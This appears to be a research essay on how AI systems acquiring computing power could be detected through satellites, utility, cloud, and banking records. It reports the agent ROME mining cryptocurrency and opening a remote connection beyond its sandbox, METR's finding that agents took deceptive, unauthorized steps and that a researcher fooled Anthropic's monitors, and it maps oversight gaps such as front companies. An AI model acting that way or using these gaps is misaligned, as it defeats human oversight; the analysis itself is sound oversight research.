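| 10,000 | 10 MW | ground-level towers or a large water-cooled plant | much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers, long boxes on a roof or a concrete pad | hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | a few packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

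At 1 MW, manufacturers' standard designs have no cooling towers. At 0.1 MW, everything fits into a 12-meter container with outdoor units like those behind many shops. A better camera would not help much to identify such a site, because its outdoor equipment is the same as a shop's.

Joshua Clymer tested recognition directly in 2025 with a program that classifies satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The result fits the account of cooling equipment, but four sites are very few. A program that recognized half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about once in 16 tries. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so recognition might start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many larger sites the program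 recognized or how often it mistook other buildings for data centers. Such false positives would matter at least as much as the misses in a search through millions of buildings.

They acknowledge that their 10,000 figure rests on this single open analysis. The analysis shows that outsiders can recognize some sites of that size, but it doesn't establish the smallest size they could recognize. Intelligence agencies may be better at recognizing smaller sites. Some sites above 10 MW are also harder to recognize. Standard Amazon data centers, for example, have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet Epoch AI says one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. It expects this design to become less practical as chips put out more heat in less space.

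### Finding a building, and finding out who uses it

Recognizing a data center in a satellite image is easier than knowing where to look for one. Epoch AI has a second dataset, which covers large AI data centers, and its analysts usually start their search with news reports, company announcements, social media or other databases. They learned from a newspaper that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, so they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, coming across some that belonged to Amazon and Microsoft while looking for one of Meta's in Ohio.

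Once they have a location, the analysts look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. Local permits often provide more detail. The generators usually burn diesel, so the owner normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application may give the number of generators, their capacity and sometimes the building plans.

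Epoch AI also uses the number and type of cooling units to estimate how much power the computers can use. At a Google site in Omaha, seven towers with two fans each implied 210.5 MW of cooling, which almost exactly matched a permit. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That is accurate enough to rank the world's data centers, but not to notice an extra 10 MW of chips at a 100 MW site.

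When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote in July 2026, the facilities Epoch AI had located held 15% of the 20.2 million chips. Epoch AI's estimate for December 2026 is 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. It has focused on the largest sites, and it warns that many data centers below 100 MW could together hold significant compute. So after more than a year of work, a specialist group may still be missing over half of the world's AI compute, even though nobody is deliberately hiding most of it. A government with access to tax and utility records could probably find much more.

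The largest collections of chips are much easier to find. Of the 96 data centers Epoch AI covers, only two have more than a million H100-equivalents: SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis and the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. An AI system that put a million chips of its own in one place would have one of the world's three largest known data centers.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is more cautious about satellites than Koopmanschap and Barten. It deals mainly with sites of at least 50 to 100 MW and describes ordinary satellite images as poorly suited to discovering even sites that large, because the buildings may look too generic. Images are much better for tracking construction at a known site. In April 2025, the builder of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were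 complete. But an image taken less than three weeks earlier showed stretches of bare ground where part of the building would stand, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August.

Data centers usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, so anyone who notices a large new site early has a long time to investigate before its chips do any work. The wait would also slow the accumulation, because a system that had to build for 18 months before each expansion could not double its resources every three months that way. It could save time by moving into an existing building, as xAI did in Memphis with its first Colossus data center, which the company says took 122 days.

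Building quickly left other traces at xAI's site. The local utility published the locations and capacities of the substations, and xAI also installed gas turbines. Local authorities had offered it permits for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs in spring 2025 showed 35. After the public complained, xAI began removing the extra ones. The people who arranged the flight already knew where the site was and who owned it, so they only had to count the turbines.

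Ownership and use are much harder to establish from outside. Satellite images don't show the computers inside a finished building or what they are doing. Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it or how much of it they use, because AI companies often keep their rental agreements secret. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists the chips, power and cost of a site with the computing power of about 199,000 H100 chips, but gives its user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)".

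The name on a permit may not help either. American data center projects often operate under obscure holding companies for as long as possible, according to *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, a newsletter article from the data vendor Cleanview. Meta used one called Wildcat LLC. It would therefore be quite normal for an investigator to find an unknown company behind a new data center.

### What the power company can tell

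Most commercial buildings use more electricity by day than by night, while a data center draws a high and almost constant load. The utility records this pattern and would certainly notice a new customer that wanted 10 MW, but it would have less reason to suspect anything unusual, because many other sites draw similar loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim, probably too low, that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide were above 10 MW in 2023. American energy officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run day and night.

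Below that size, the number of comparable sites grows quickly. Pilz and Heim estimate that there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW, and the United States alone has millions of mid-sized commercial electricity customers among which a constant load of 0.1 MW would not stand out. If a utility investigated every customer with such a load, nearly all of them would be ordinary businesses such as cold stores and telephone exchanges.

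Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining electricity records with images, which they regard as independent sources. This should work well for a building that looks like a warehouse but uses as much power as a factory. It would help less in ruling out innocent buildings, because a large hospital's big chillers and steady load have the same cause. Utility records also miss a site that generates all its own power, although its power plant may be visible in images.

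Thermal images could provide another check. In March 2026 the British company SatVu launched a satellite that takes them at a resolution of 3.5 meters, and the Federation of American Scientists expects that level of detail to show useful features of data centers. SatVu told DataCentreNews UK that such images capture activity day and night, and that a future group of satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day. If the company's claims hold up, analysts could tell whether a building was operating, which ordinary photographs don't show, but not who the tenant was.

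Illegal cryptocurrency mining cost Malaysia's main utility, Tenaga Nasional, about 4.6 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion) between 2020 and August 2025, according to the country's energy ministry. The ministry counted about 13,800 premises, so the average loss was about $80,000 per site. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would pay for a steady load of about 90 kilowatts for a year, close to the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten find no distinctive signal. At the same price, all the sites together drew an average of about 220 MW over the period, enough to power about 200,000 H100-equivalents.

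The miners had bypassed their electricity meters. Tenaga could compare the power passing through a local substation with the power it billed to the customers there, and investigators used drones with heat-sensing cameras. The authorities had known about illegal mining for years. In July 2021, police in Miri crushed more than a thousand seized machines with a steamroller. The losses went on for at least four more years, partly because each raid removed only one small site. It isn't clear from the ministry's total how long a typical site ran before anyone found it.

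The most important detail for computers an AI system owns is that the miners were stealing electricity. The utility, Tenaga, found them through missing payments, even when their buildings looked ordinary. If a company paid for its 90 kilowatts, Tenaga's accounts would balance and it would have no reason to send a drone.

### Deliberate concealment

The estimates for cooling and power assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They reasoned about detection methods but did not test them on concealed sites, and they say this part needs more investigation. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider the seabed a less likely hiding place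 than underground or disguised sites on land, because building and maintaining an underwater data center would be difficult and comparatively visible.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes concentrating on chips because secret buildings are hard to find. Inspectors would locate the chips at the factory or through declarations and visits, then track them with cameras or with on-chip security features that report their location. The plan depends on suppliers, because it fails if chips leave the supply chain unrecorded. Scher and Thiergart also point out that operators will increasingly be able to train one AI model across many data centers, so a search for one enormous building could miss the whole operation.

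According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Scher and Thiergart propose power monitoring as one way to find hidden sites. But Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors who already know about a site would struggle to infer from its power draw what the chips are doing, at least if a well-funded state is trying to mislead them. Temporary access to the computer code would make this easier.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose putting power meters inside data centers to check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing. They consider this method promising but technically unsolved. It would also require access to the building, so it could not help inspectors find a site they didn't know about. They treat satellite images and public records as useful but less robust supplements to their main methods.

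Both groups put more trust in information from people, at least in the short term. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective, and both methods have long precedents in other fields. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs simple and nearly ready to use, but call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, considers an operation spread over tens of thousands of small sites. Technicians would have to visit every site for setup and maintenance, and MIRI argues that nobody could guarantee that all of them would stay silent.

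### When the owner is an AI system

An AI system would find it much harder than a state to hide a data center. A government can close its airspace, order its utility to keep quiet and turn inspectors away. An AI system can do none of this unless it already has authority over such institutions, so the police could visit its building and the power company would hand over its records. It would also need people to sign the lease, clear the chips through customs, connect the power and replace broken parts. Each of them could later tell an investigator who had hired them.

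The system would have an easier time in another respect. Under the agreements that these researchers imagine, an undeclared collection of chips is itself a violation, so an inspector would only have to find it. If there is no such agreement, a company is generally allowed to own 10,000 H100-equivalents without declaring them. If the system worked through human partners, as in Karnofsky's scenario, satellite images, permits and utility records would correctly show an AI data center with a human owner, and none would trigger an alert.

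This also weakens the case for relying on whistleblowers. The technicians in MIRI's example would be working during a ban, when any unexplained row of AI servers should make them suspicious. A technician who maintains servers for an unfamiliar finance company has nothing to report unless he knows who is really giving the orders. The chance of exposure therefore depends less on how many people have access to a site than on how many of them know enough to suspect something. That might be only the person who set up the company, or nobody if the AI system hired its staff remotely under a false human identity.

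The size estimates from treaty research therefore apply most directly to an AI system that tries to keep its building secret. If the system operates openly behind a company, investigators may already have the address but still need to establish who controls the owner. The physical evidence can help by giving them someone to question and a power supply to cut. A system that used chips in other people's data centers would not leave them a lease of its own or a new grid connection.

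## Rented computing and use inside AI companies

An AI system can also run on chips that somebody else owns. It might rent them through its own account, use another customer's account, or run on the clusters of the company that built it. Renting creates business records, including regular bills.

### What a rental leaves behind

| Record | What it contains | Who normally looks at it |
|---|---|---|
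| Account | name, address, contact details, places from which people log in | the provider's sales and fraud staff |
| Payment details | the card, bank account or company that pays | the provider's finance staff and the payer's bank |
| Quota | the most hardware the account may use at once | the provider, when the customer asks for more |
| Usage records | which hardware ran, and for how many hours | the provider's billing and maintenance staff |
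| Bill | the price of that usage | whoever pays |

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that cloud providers help governments oversee AI, much as banks help them detect money laundering. They studied the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six providers. They found that customers can falsify much of the identifying information they give, but can hardly alter the billing data on hardware and hours. Providers also record power use and network traffic, and some record how hard each chip is working. They normally can't inspect a customer's code or data, because they design their services to keep both private, so they know very little about what a rental is used for.

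The payer is usually the first to object, because it loses money and knows what it meant to buy. At $2 per chip-hour, 10,000 H100-equivalents cost about $480,000 a day, or $14.6 million a month. A firm that normally spends $100,000 a month on cloud services would dispute such a bill immediately. At a company that spends $1 billion a month, the same amount would add 1.5%, and the finance staff who pay the bill may not know which jobs the engineers started. To find out, they would have to ask and get a true answer.

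The provider has less reason to complain, since the extra usage brings in revenue, unless the payment fails or a bank reverses a charge to a stolen card. A payer who waits for a monthly bill may learn of the usage several weeks after it began, although many customers set spending alerts that warn them sooner.

In cryptojacking, criminals mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. They keep the coins while the victims pay for the hardware and electricity. Victims may notice a higher bill or slower machines, or their security software may detect the mining program or its network traffic.

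Cryptojacking resembles an AI system's use of a stolen account, but it probably makes detection look easier than it would be for an AI system. Investigators can measure the time to discovery only in discovered cases, so any average leaves out miners who are still undetected. Mining also produces traffic that security products are built to recognize, whereas an AI system that used stolen chips to answer paying customers' questions would produce much the same traffic as any other AI service.

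### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

In one case, the miner was an AI agent named ROME. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by ROME's developers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes the incident. They were training ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and is adjusted to score better. ROME attempted its tasks in sandboxes, computing environments meant to limit what it could reach.

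Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. They included attempts to reach machines on the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as badly configured network controls or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs.

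The engineers then compared the times of the firewall alerts with their training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with particular episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code, and the model's logs showed it starting the actions that led to the traffic. None of its tasks included or required mining. The team concluded that ROME had taken some of the graphics processors reserved for its training and used them for mining. The model had also opened a remote-access connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address.

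The developers don't say how many chips ROME used, for how long, or what the mining earned, so nobody can compare the incident with the 10,000 H100-equivalents of the smallest reference size. They also don't say who would have received the coins. If the payments went to a stranger, ROME may have run a malicious program that it came across while working, but if ROME set up the payments itself, the case for deliberate acquisition is much stronger. The developers call the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training, but the evidence they describe shows more clearly which system started the mining than why it did so. Separate episodes of mining also don't amount to lasting control over the chips.

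*Let It Flow* reports that the first sign of trouble came from security monitoring, not from the training results. The developers mention higher operating costs as one consequence of the mining, but they don't mention costs when describing how they found it. This suggests that a payer who expects heavy use may be slow to notice some extra use, even when it does not benefit them.

The team could trace the traffic to ROME because it had both the firewall's alerts and detailed logs of the model's actions. With rented chips, the provider usually has the network records and the customer has the logs. If the customer were a front company for the AI system, the provider might see that something was wrong on its machines but lack the logs needed to trace the problem to the AI system.

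In response, the developers built training tasks that contained similar security hazards, along with examples of how to complete them safely. They hoped ROME would learn to avoid such behaviour on its own, and they called for more research on the problem.

### When nobody has a reason to complain

If an AI system earned enough to rent its own chips and paid every bill on time, the provider would gain a good customer, the bank would see regular payments, and nobody would have a loss to report. The same would be true if the system used an approved account whose owner thought the money was well spent.

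Chinese companies' use of rented chips shows how large a lawful activity can become in public view. American export rules stopped these companies from buying the most advanced AI chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that in the mid-2020s they nevertheless appeared able to lawfully rent time on the same chips in data centers outside China. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, out of proportion to their economies, and analysts regularly remarked on it.

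The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency in charge of export controls, previously advised that its rules did not cover the service of providing computing capacity. The law firm WilmerHale's briefing *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and describes the agency's new rule, issued in November 2026, as a significant policy shift. Three years earlier, the agency had banned exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. According to the National Law Review, the agency now maintains that this ban covered rented computing all along.

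The providers in this case presumably knew who many of their customers were, and the trade statistics were public. The delay came from deciding whether the activity was a problem and which rule applied. An AI system that rented chips through a legitimate company would benefit from the same uncertainty, and officials would also have to discover that an AI system was involved.

### Asking customers who they are

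Heim and colleagues propose that providers verify the identity of customers who rent very large clusters, keep records, check what these customers say about their work, and cut off those who break the rules. Providers already close accounts routinely. Few customers need so much computing, so providers could investigate each one thoroughly. Banks do this for high-risk customers, sometimes commissioning intelligence reports on the people who ultimately own a company. Such a check could be very useful against an AI system that uses a front company, because investigators would look beyond the name on the account.

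Heim and colleagues also suggest that customers declare what they intend to do with the chips, so that the provider can compare the declaration with measurements of the hardware. Training a large model, for instance, tends to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, exchanging data with each other in regular patterns but sending little to the internet. In one set of experiments, classifiers distinguished AI jobs based on ten different model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that real data centers would match this figure, because the experimenters had mostly run the jobs themselves under fairly uniform conditions. Even a 5% error rate may be far too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

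This check helps only when a customer misstates the type of work. An AI system that rented chips to run copies of itself for paying clients could truthfully declare that it was operating a model, and the measurements would match. The provider could still calculate the maximum amount of work. In a year, 10,000 H100-equivalents can perform at most about 3 × 10^26 operations, whatever the customer does with them. Heim and colleagues recommend this kind of accounting because it works without access to the customer's code.

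A customer can also divide its work among several providers, none of which sees the total. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to report in a common format so that regulators can combine their records. They would apply the same duties to AI companies that run their own data centers, so that a developer couldn't avoid oversight by calling its use internal.

The US Department of Commerce proposed a narrower version in January 2024. It would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report the use of their services for training large AI models, according to a law firm's summary, Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). The proposal carried out a 2021 presidential order on malicious cyber activity and a 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked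 the 2023 order in January 2025. The AGORA database of AI laws lists the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy collected in March 2025.

The rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026, makes some suppliers investigate their customers, but for a different purpose. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it restricts the supply of American chip technology to overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Data centers and chip exporters have to find out whether anyone in those countries directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

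The threshold is low compared with the reference sizes. A license is required when such companies can use more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", an export-control measure of chip power, at one data center or a linked group. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers must treat a refusal or inability to provide enough information as a warning sign. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) suggests that where intermediaries resell the capacity, suppliers may also need to know more about their customers' customers and how they use it.

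These duties could help in some investigations of AI systems, because a supplier that has traced a company's ownership can tell investigators whom to question. But the rule concerns owners' nationality, and a front company with no ties to the listed countries would pass the check if its documents were in order. Neither the 2024 proposal nor the 2026 rule requires American providers to verify American customers. Heim and colleagues had recommended also covering domestic customers, at least those using enough computing to train the most advanced models.

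### Agents on their developer's own machines

When an AI system runs on its developer's clusters, there is no outside customer to identify. The developer pays for all the chips and expects its agents to use many of them, so it has to distinguish unauthorized work from a large amount of similar work that its staff requested.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers 16 February to 16 March 2026, found that agents at four AI companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust. In particular, they could not hide a deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or keep it running through a high-priority effort to shut it down.

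METR found that agents completed some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, especially where progress was easy to check. They did much worse on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an opponent. On hard tasks, they routinely took deceptive or unauthorized steps to finish the work or appear to finish it. Outside artificial tests, however, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. ROME's mining doesn't clearly contradict this, since nobody has established what it was for.

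The conclusion about hiding applies once a company is actively investigating, and whether it starts investigating depends on its monitoring. METR found that real monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. A METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving model, defeated the existing monitors with modest effort.

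Unlike the agents, the researcher could plan and take notes without the monitors reading them. METR says the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had read this material. The most advanced models needed to reason in ordinary language to solve hard tasks, and a monitor can read that reasoning, so METR thought the models of the time would find it very hard to defeat the monitors. This is good evidence for early 2026, but it would be much weaker if later models could plan without writing their reasoning down or learned to write misleading reasoning.

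The participating companies also had some influence over what METR could publish. Each could redact or anonymize the information it had shared, and could withdraw without public notice before approving its release. METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It stands by its conclusions and had unusually close access to the companies' models and internal information. It expected agents to become substantially better at sustaining rogue deployments within months, and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

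Agents already do much more work than they did at the time of METR's assessment. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A rogue group of 100 agents would be about 0.3% of that number.

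Anthropic says an automated monitor checks every action by these agents before they carry it out. In August, the monitor analyzed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. Another automated system examines the agents' work afterwards. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious go to human staff.

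Automated systems settle all but about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. This may be sensible, because genuine cases are probably rare and people couldn't read 100,000 transcripts carefully every week. But if the automated review dismisses a real case, no person will see it unless something else draws attention to it. The published figures show how much Anthropic checks, but not how many harmful actions pass the checks or how many blocked actions were harmless. Anthropic says it designed the monitoring to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents as well as immediate threats. An outside test of that claim would be more informative than the number of blocked actions.

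Anthropic also reported that, in a sample week in July, about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development went to safety work. For research carried out by AI, the share was 12%. These figures involve some judgment. Computing that advanced safety and capability equally counted as capability work, Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company can evidently sort its computing by broad purpose, but establishing that a person wanted each job to run is much harder.

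The researchers who share the clusters may be better placed to notice a diversion. When chips are scarce, a team that loses some of its allocation to an unexplained job has reason to complain, much like a customer with an inflated bill. But its members must be able to tell which jobs are theirs, which gets harder as agents start more jobs for them.

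## Money and ownership

An AI system that rents or buys chips from an outside company has to pay for them. At the smallest reference size, rent is about $14.6 million a month, and payments that large normally go through banks, which must monitor their customers for signs of crime. Governments have required this monitoring for decades, so there is a record of how often a financial trace produces an alert and how often anyone acts on it.

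### From a payment to a report

When a company opens a bank account in the United States, it generally has to name a person who controls it and anyone who owns at least 25% of it. The bank also asks what the company does and how much money it expects to handle. Monitoring software then compares the company's payments with that description and with known patterns of money laundering. When the software flags a payment, an employee looks for an innocent explanation and, if there is none, the bank files a suspicious activity report.

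The reports go to a financial intelligence unit, an agency that analyzes them and shares them with investigators. The American unit is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), banks must report transactions that add up to $5,000 or more if they suspect money laundering, another crime or an attempt to get around the reporting rules. They must also report payments that have no apparent lawful purpose or are out of character for the customer, unless they find a reasonable explanation.

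The $5,000 threshold hardly matters for sums as large as a data center's rent. GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, cites an analysis in which doubling the threshold would have removed only 21% of suspicious activity reports in 2018. The exception for transactions with a reasonable explanation matters much more. A young AI company that pays a cloud provider $14.6 million a month is doing what its bank would expect, and it has the contract and invoices to explain the payments.

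Reporting also takes time. A bank normally has 30 days to file a report after it first detects something suspicious, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. Resources that doubled every three months would grow by about a quarter in 30 days and by more than half in 60.

### How many reports lead anywhere

American institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, or about 13,000 a day, in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. They also filed 21.5 million reports of cash transactions above $10,000, which the law requires even when nothing looks suspicious.

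The results are much harder to count. FinCEN's review covers five FBI programs, ranging from complex financial crime to terrorism. The people under investigation in those programs appeared in about 20,000 of the year's suspicious activity reports, or 0.4%. This is only a rough indication, because other agencies use the reports too and some reports may appear under more than one program. The FBI arrested 5,957 people with some link to bank filings, but a link doesn't show that the filing helped to catch them.

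Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, open a few thousand cases a year. In 88.6% of the cases they opened in 2025, a bank or other business had filed at least one report connected with the main suspect, but only 11.7% of the cases, a few hundred, began with a filing. In the others, the investigators already had a suspect and used the database of filings to learn more. A company with an AI system behind it could appear in that database for years before anyone had a reason to search for its name.

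Sources told BuzzFeed News, for its investigation into leaked filings, that most of the reports are never read. Even if that is true, an unread report can still turn up in a later search, and agencies ran 63.9 million searches in fiscal 2025. In FinCEN's own survey, 90% of users said the data helped them identify new leads, though FinCEN warns that the low response rate may make the survey less useful.

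Nobody has good enough records to settle the matter. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies gave FinCEN only limited data on how they used the reports or whether the reports affected cases. GAO (2024) added that the government doesn't collect comprehensive data on financial crime across agencies, which makes it hard to know whether its efforts work.

Authorities seem to recover little criminal money. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that governments seized less than 1% of illicit flows, probably around 0.2%. Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated in 2016 that EU countries had frozen 2.2% of criminal profits at least temporarily between 2010 and 2014, and confiscated 1.1%. Both estimates are old, and both divide an incomplete count of seizures by a guess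 at how much money criminals hide. They also measure recovery, which comes well after attribution, since police may know about a fortune for years without being able to seize it.

### Payments that nobody monitored

A bank can also leave most of its payments unmonitored. TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to money laundering conspiracy and related charges in October 2024. *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (IRS, 2024) reports that 92% of the bank's transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024. The unmonitored transactions included domestic clearinghouse transfers, which companies commonly use to pay wages and suppliers, and most checks.

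TD Bank still had records of these payments, and an investigator who knew which customer to ask about could have obtained them. But the bank's software never examined the payments, so it could not raise alerts about them. The bank's regulators and its own auditors had repeatedly pointed out problems with the monitoring. Senior executives still insisted that the budget should not rise from year to year, and the bank postponed or canceled the improvements.

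Three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank between 2019 and 2023. In one of the schemes, a jewelry business moved nearly $120 million through shell accounts over two years before the bank reported it. That $120 million would rent 10,000 H100-equivalents for about eight months.

Better software would not have fixed every failure. The operators of the largest scheme deposited large amounts of cash in front of the bank's staff and gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards to keep processing it. In another scheme, five employees conspired with the launderers. The bank also allowed more than $5 billion of transactions in accounts it had already decided to close.

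TD Bank is an extreme case, the largest American bank ever to plead guilty to failures of this kind, so other banks probably monitor much more. But the gap in its monitoring lasted more than six years, even though the law required monitoring and inspectors visited regularly. Anyone who argues that a bank would notice an AI system's payments has to assume that the bank examines them.

### Stolen money and earned money

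Banks can react quickly when somebody complains. Through its Rapid Response Program, FinCEN asks foreign authorities to stop stolen money before the thieves can withdraw it. In fiscal 2025, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million to the program. Its partners froze $182.2 million of that, and victims got back $95.5 million. About half of the frozen money came from business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as someone such as a supplier or an executive and persuades a company to send a payment to the wrong account.

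These victims can tell investigators the amount, the date and the receiving account, so investigators don't have to search through millions of payments. The success rate covers only the 392 cases that reached the program, which were probably among the more promising ones, and the rate for all fraud would be much lower. Even so, an AI system that financed itself by theft would risk exposure with each new victim. To cover a year's rent at the smallest reference size, it would need to steal about as much as the program's partners froze in that year.

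If the system earned the money through a company with satisfied customers, nobody would have a loss to report. Money laundering rules deal with the proceeds of crime, and this money would come from legitimate sales.

An AI system can't legally own a company or open a bank account in its own name, so the documents would have to name a human or another company. Someone who knowingly gives a bank false information about who controls an account may be committing fraud, even if the company earns its income legally. A human founder who sincerely believed that he ran the company would not be lying. Even if the documents were false, the bank would need a reason to doubt them, and healthy revenue doesn't provide one.

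### Rules that make owners visible

Some rules reveal wealth even when it was acquired lawfully. In the United States, anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must disclose it publicly, usually within five business days if they may want to influence the company. Other rules require reports of large positions in particular markets, such as the daily reports to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission on traders with large futures holdings.

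An AI system that bought shares to gain influence over listed companies could trigger the 5% rule, but one that used its money to rent computing power might never come close. Five percent of a company worth $10 billion costs $500 million, enough to rent 10,000 H100-equivalents for nearly three years. The rule doesn't apply to shares in ordinary private companies, and no similar rule requires a company to announce that it has rented 5% of a cloud provider's chips.

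A register of beneficial owners lists the people who ultimately own or control private companies, even if other names appear on the companies' papers. According to *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Limiting Ownership Reporting Requirements to Foreign Filers* (Weber and Issar, 2026), many American and foreign companies had to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN from January 2024. An interim rule exempted American companies in March 2025, and a final rule made the exemption permanent in August 2026.

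FinCEN will also delete the information US persons have already reported, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still have to report their foreign owners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the change relieved millions of law-abiding business owners of a burden without compromising national security.

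The change makes it harder to investigate a front company formed in an American state. Companies filled in the register's forms themselves, so one controlled by an AI system would have entered a human's name, but that would have given investigators somebody to question. They can still get a name from the company's bank if they know which bank it uses. Britain, by contrast, publishes its register of company owners, and in November 2025 it began to phase in compulsory identity checks for owners and directors.

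### Large positions that nobody added up

Archegos Capital Management, an investment firm that managed founder Bill Hwang's fortune, built up enormous positions in a few companies while staying below the 5% disclosure threshold. It did this mainly through swaps in which a bank paid Archegos if a share price rose, and Archegos paid the bank if it fell. Archegos gained or lost almost as if it owned the shares, but the bank normally bought and held them.

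SEC's *Complaint* (2022), filed in court by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, traces the firm's growth.

| Date | Money invested | Total size of positions |
|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2020 | $1.6 billion | $10.2 billion |
| January 1, 2021 | $7.7 billion | $54 billion |
| March 22, 2021 | over $36 billion | over $160 billion |

Archegos's positions doubled about four times in less than a year, or roughly every three months. Between the last two dates they doubled about every 51 days. Part of the increase came from rising share prices, which the SEC says Archegos pushed up with its own purchases. By late March 2021 its positions were equivalent to more than half of the shares of ViacomCBS, a media company, and more than 70% of those of GSX Techedu, a Chinese education company.

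Archegos had arrangements with about a dozen banks and brokers. Each could see little or nothing of the firm's dealings with the others, so it had to rely on what Archegos said about the total. Some had begun to ask questions by September 2020, but according to the SEC, the firm lied to them about how concentrated its holdings were and how easily it could sell them. A jury convicted Hwang in July 2024 (*Billionaire hedge funder sipped a drink as he was found criminally responsible*, Fortune, 2024), and he received an 18-year prison sentence.

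Archegos's banks had a strong reason to find out the truth about the firm, because their own money was at risk, but they learned it only when share prices fell and Archegos couldn't pay what it owed. The firm collapsed in less than a week, and its counterparties lost more than $10 billion, according to the allegations described in Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC, CFTC and DOJ Charge Archegos and Principals*. An AI system that paid for its chips out of earnings would have no lenders, so a fall in the markets would not expose it in the same way.

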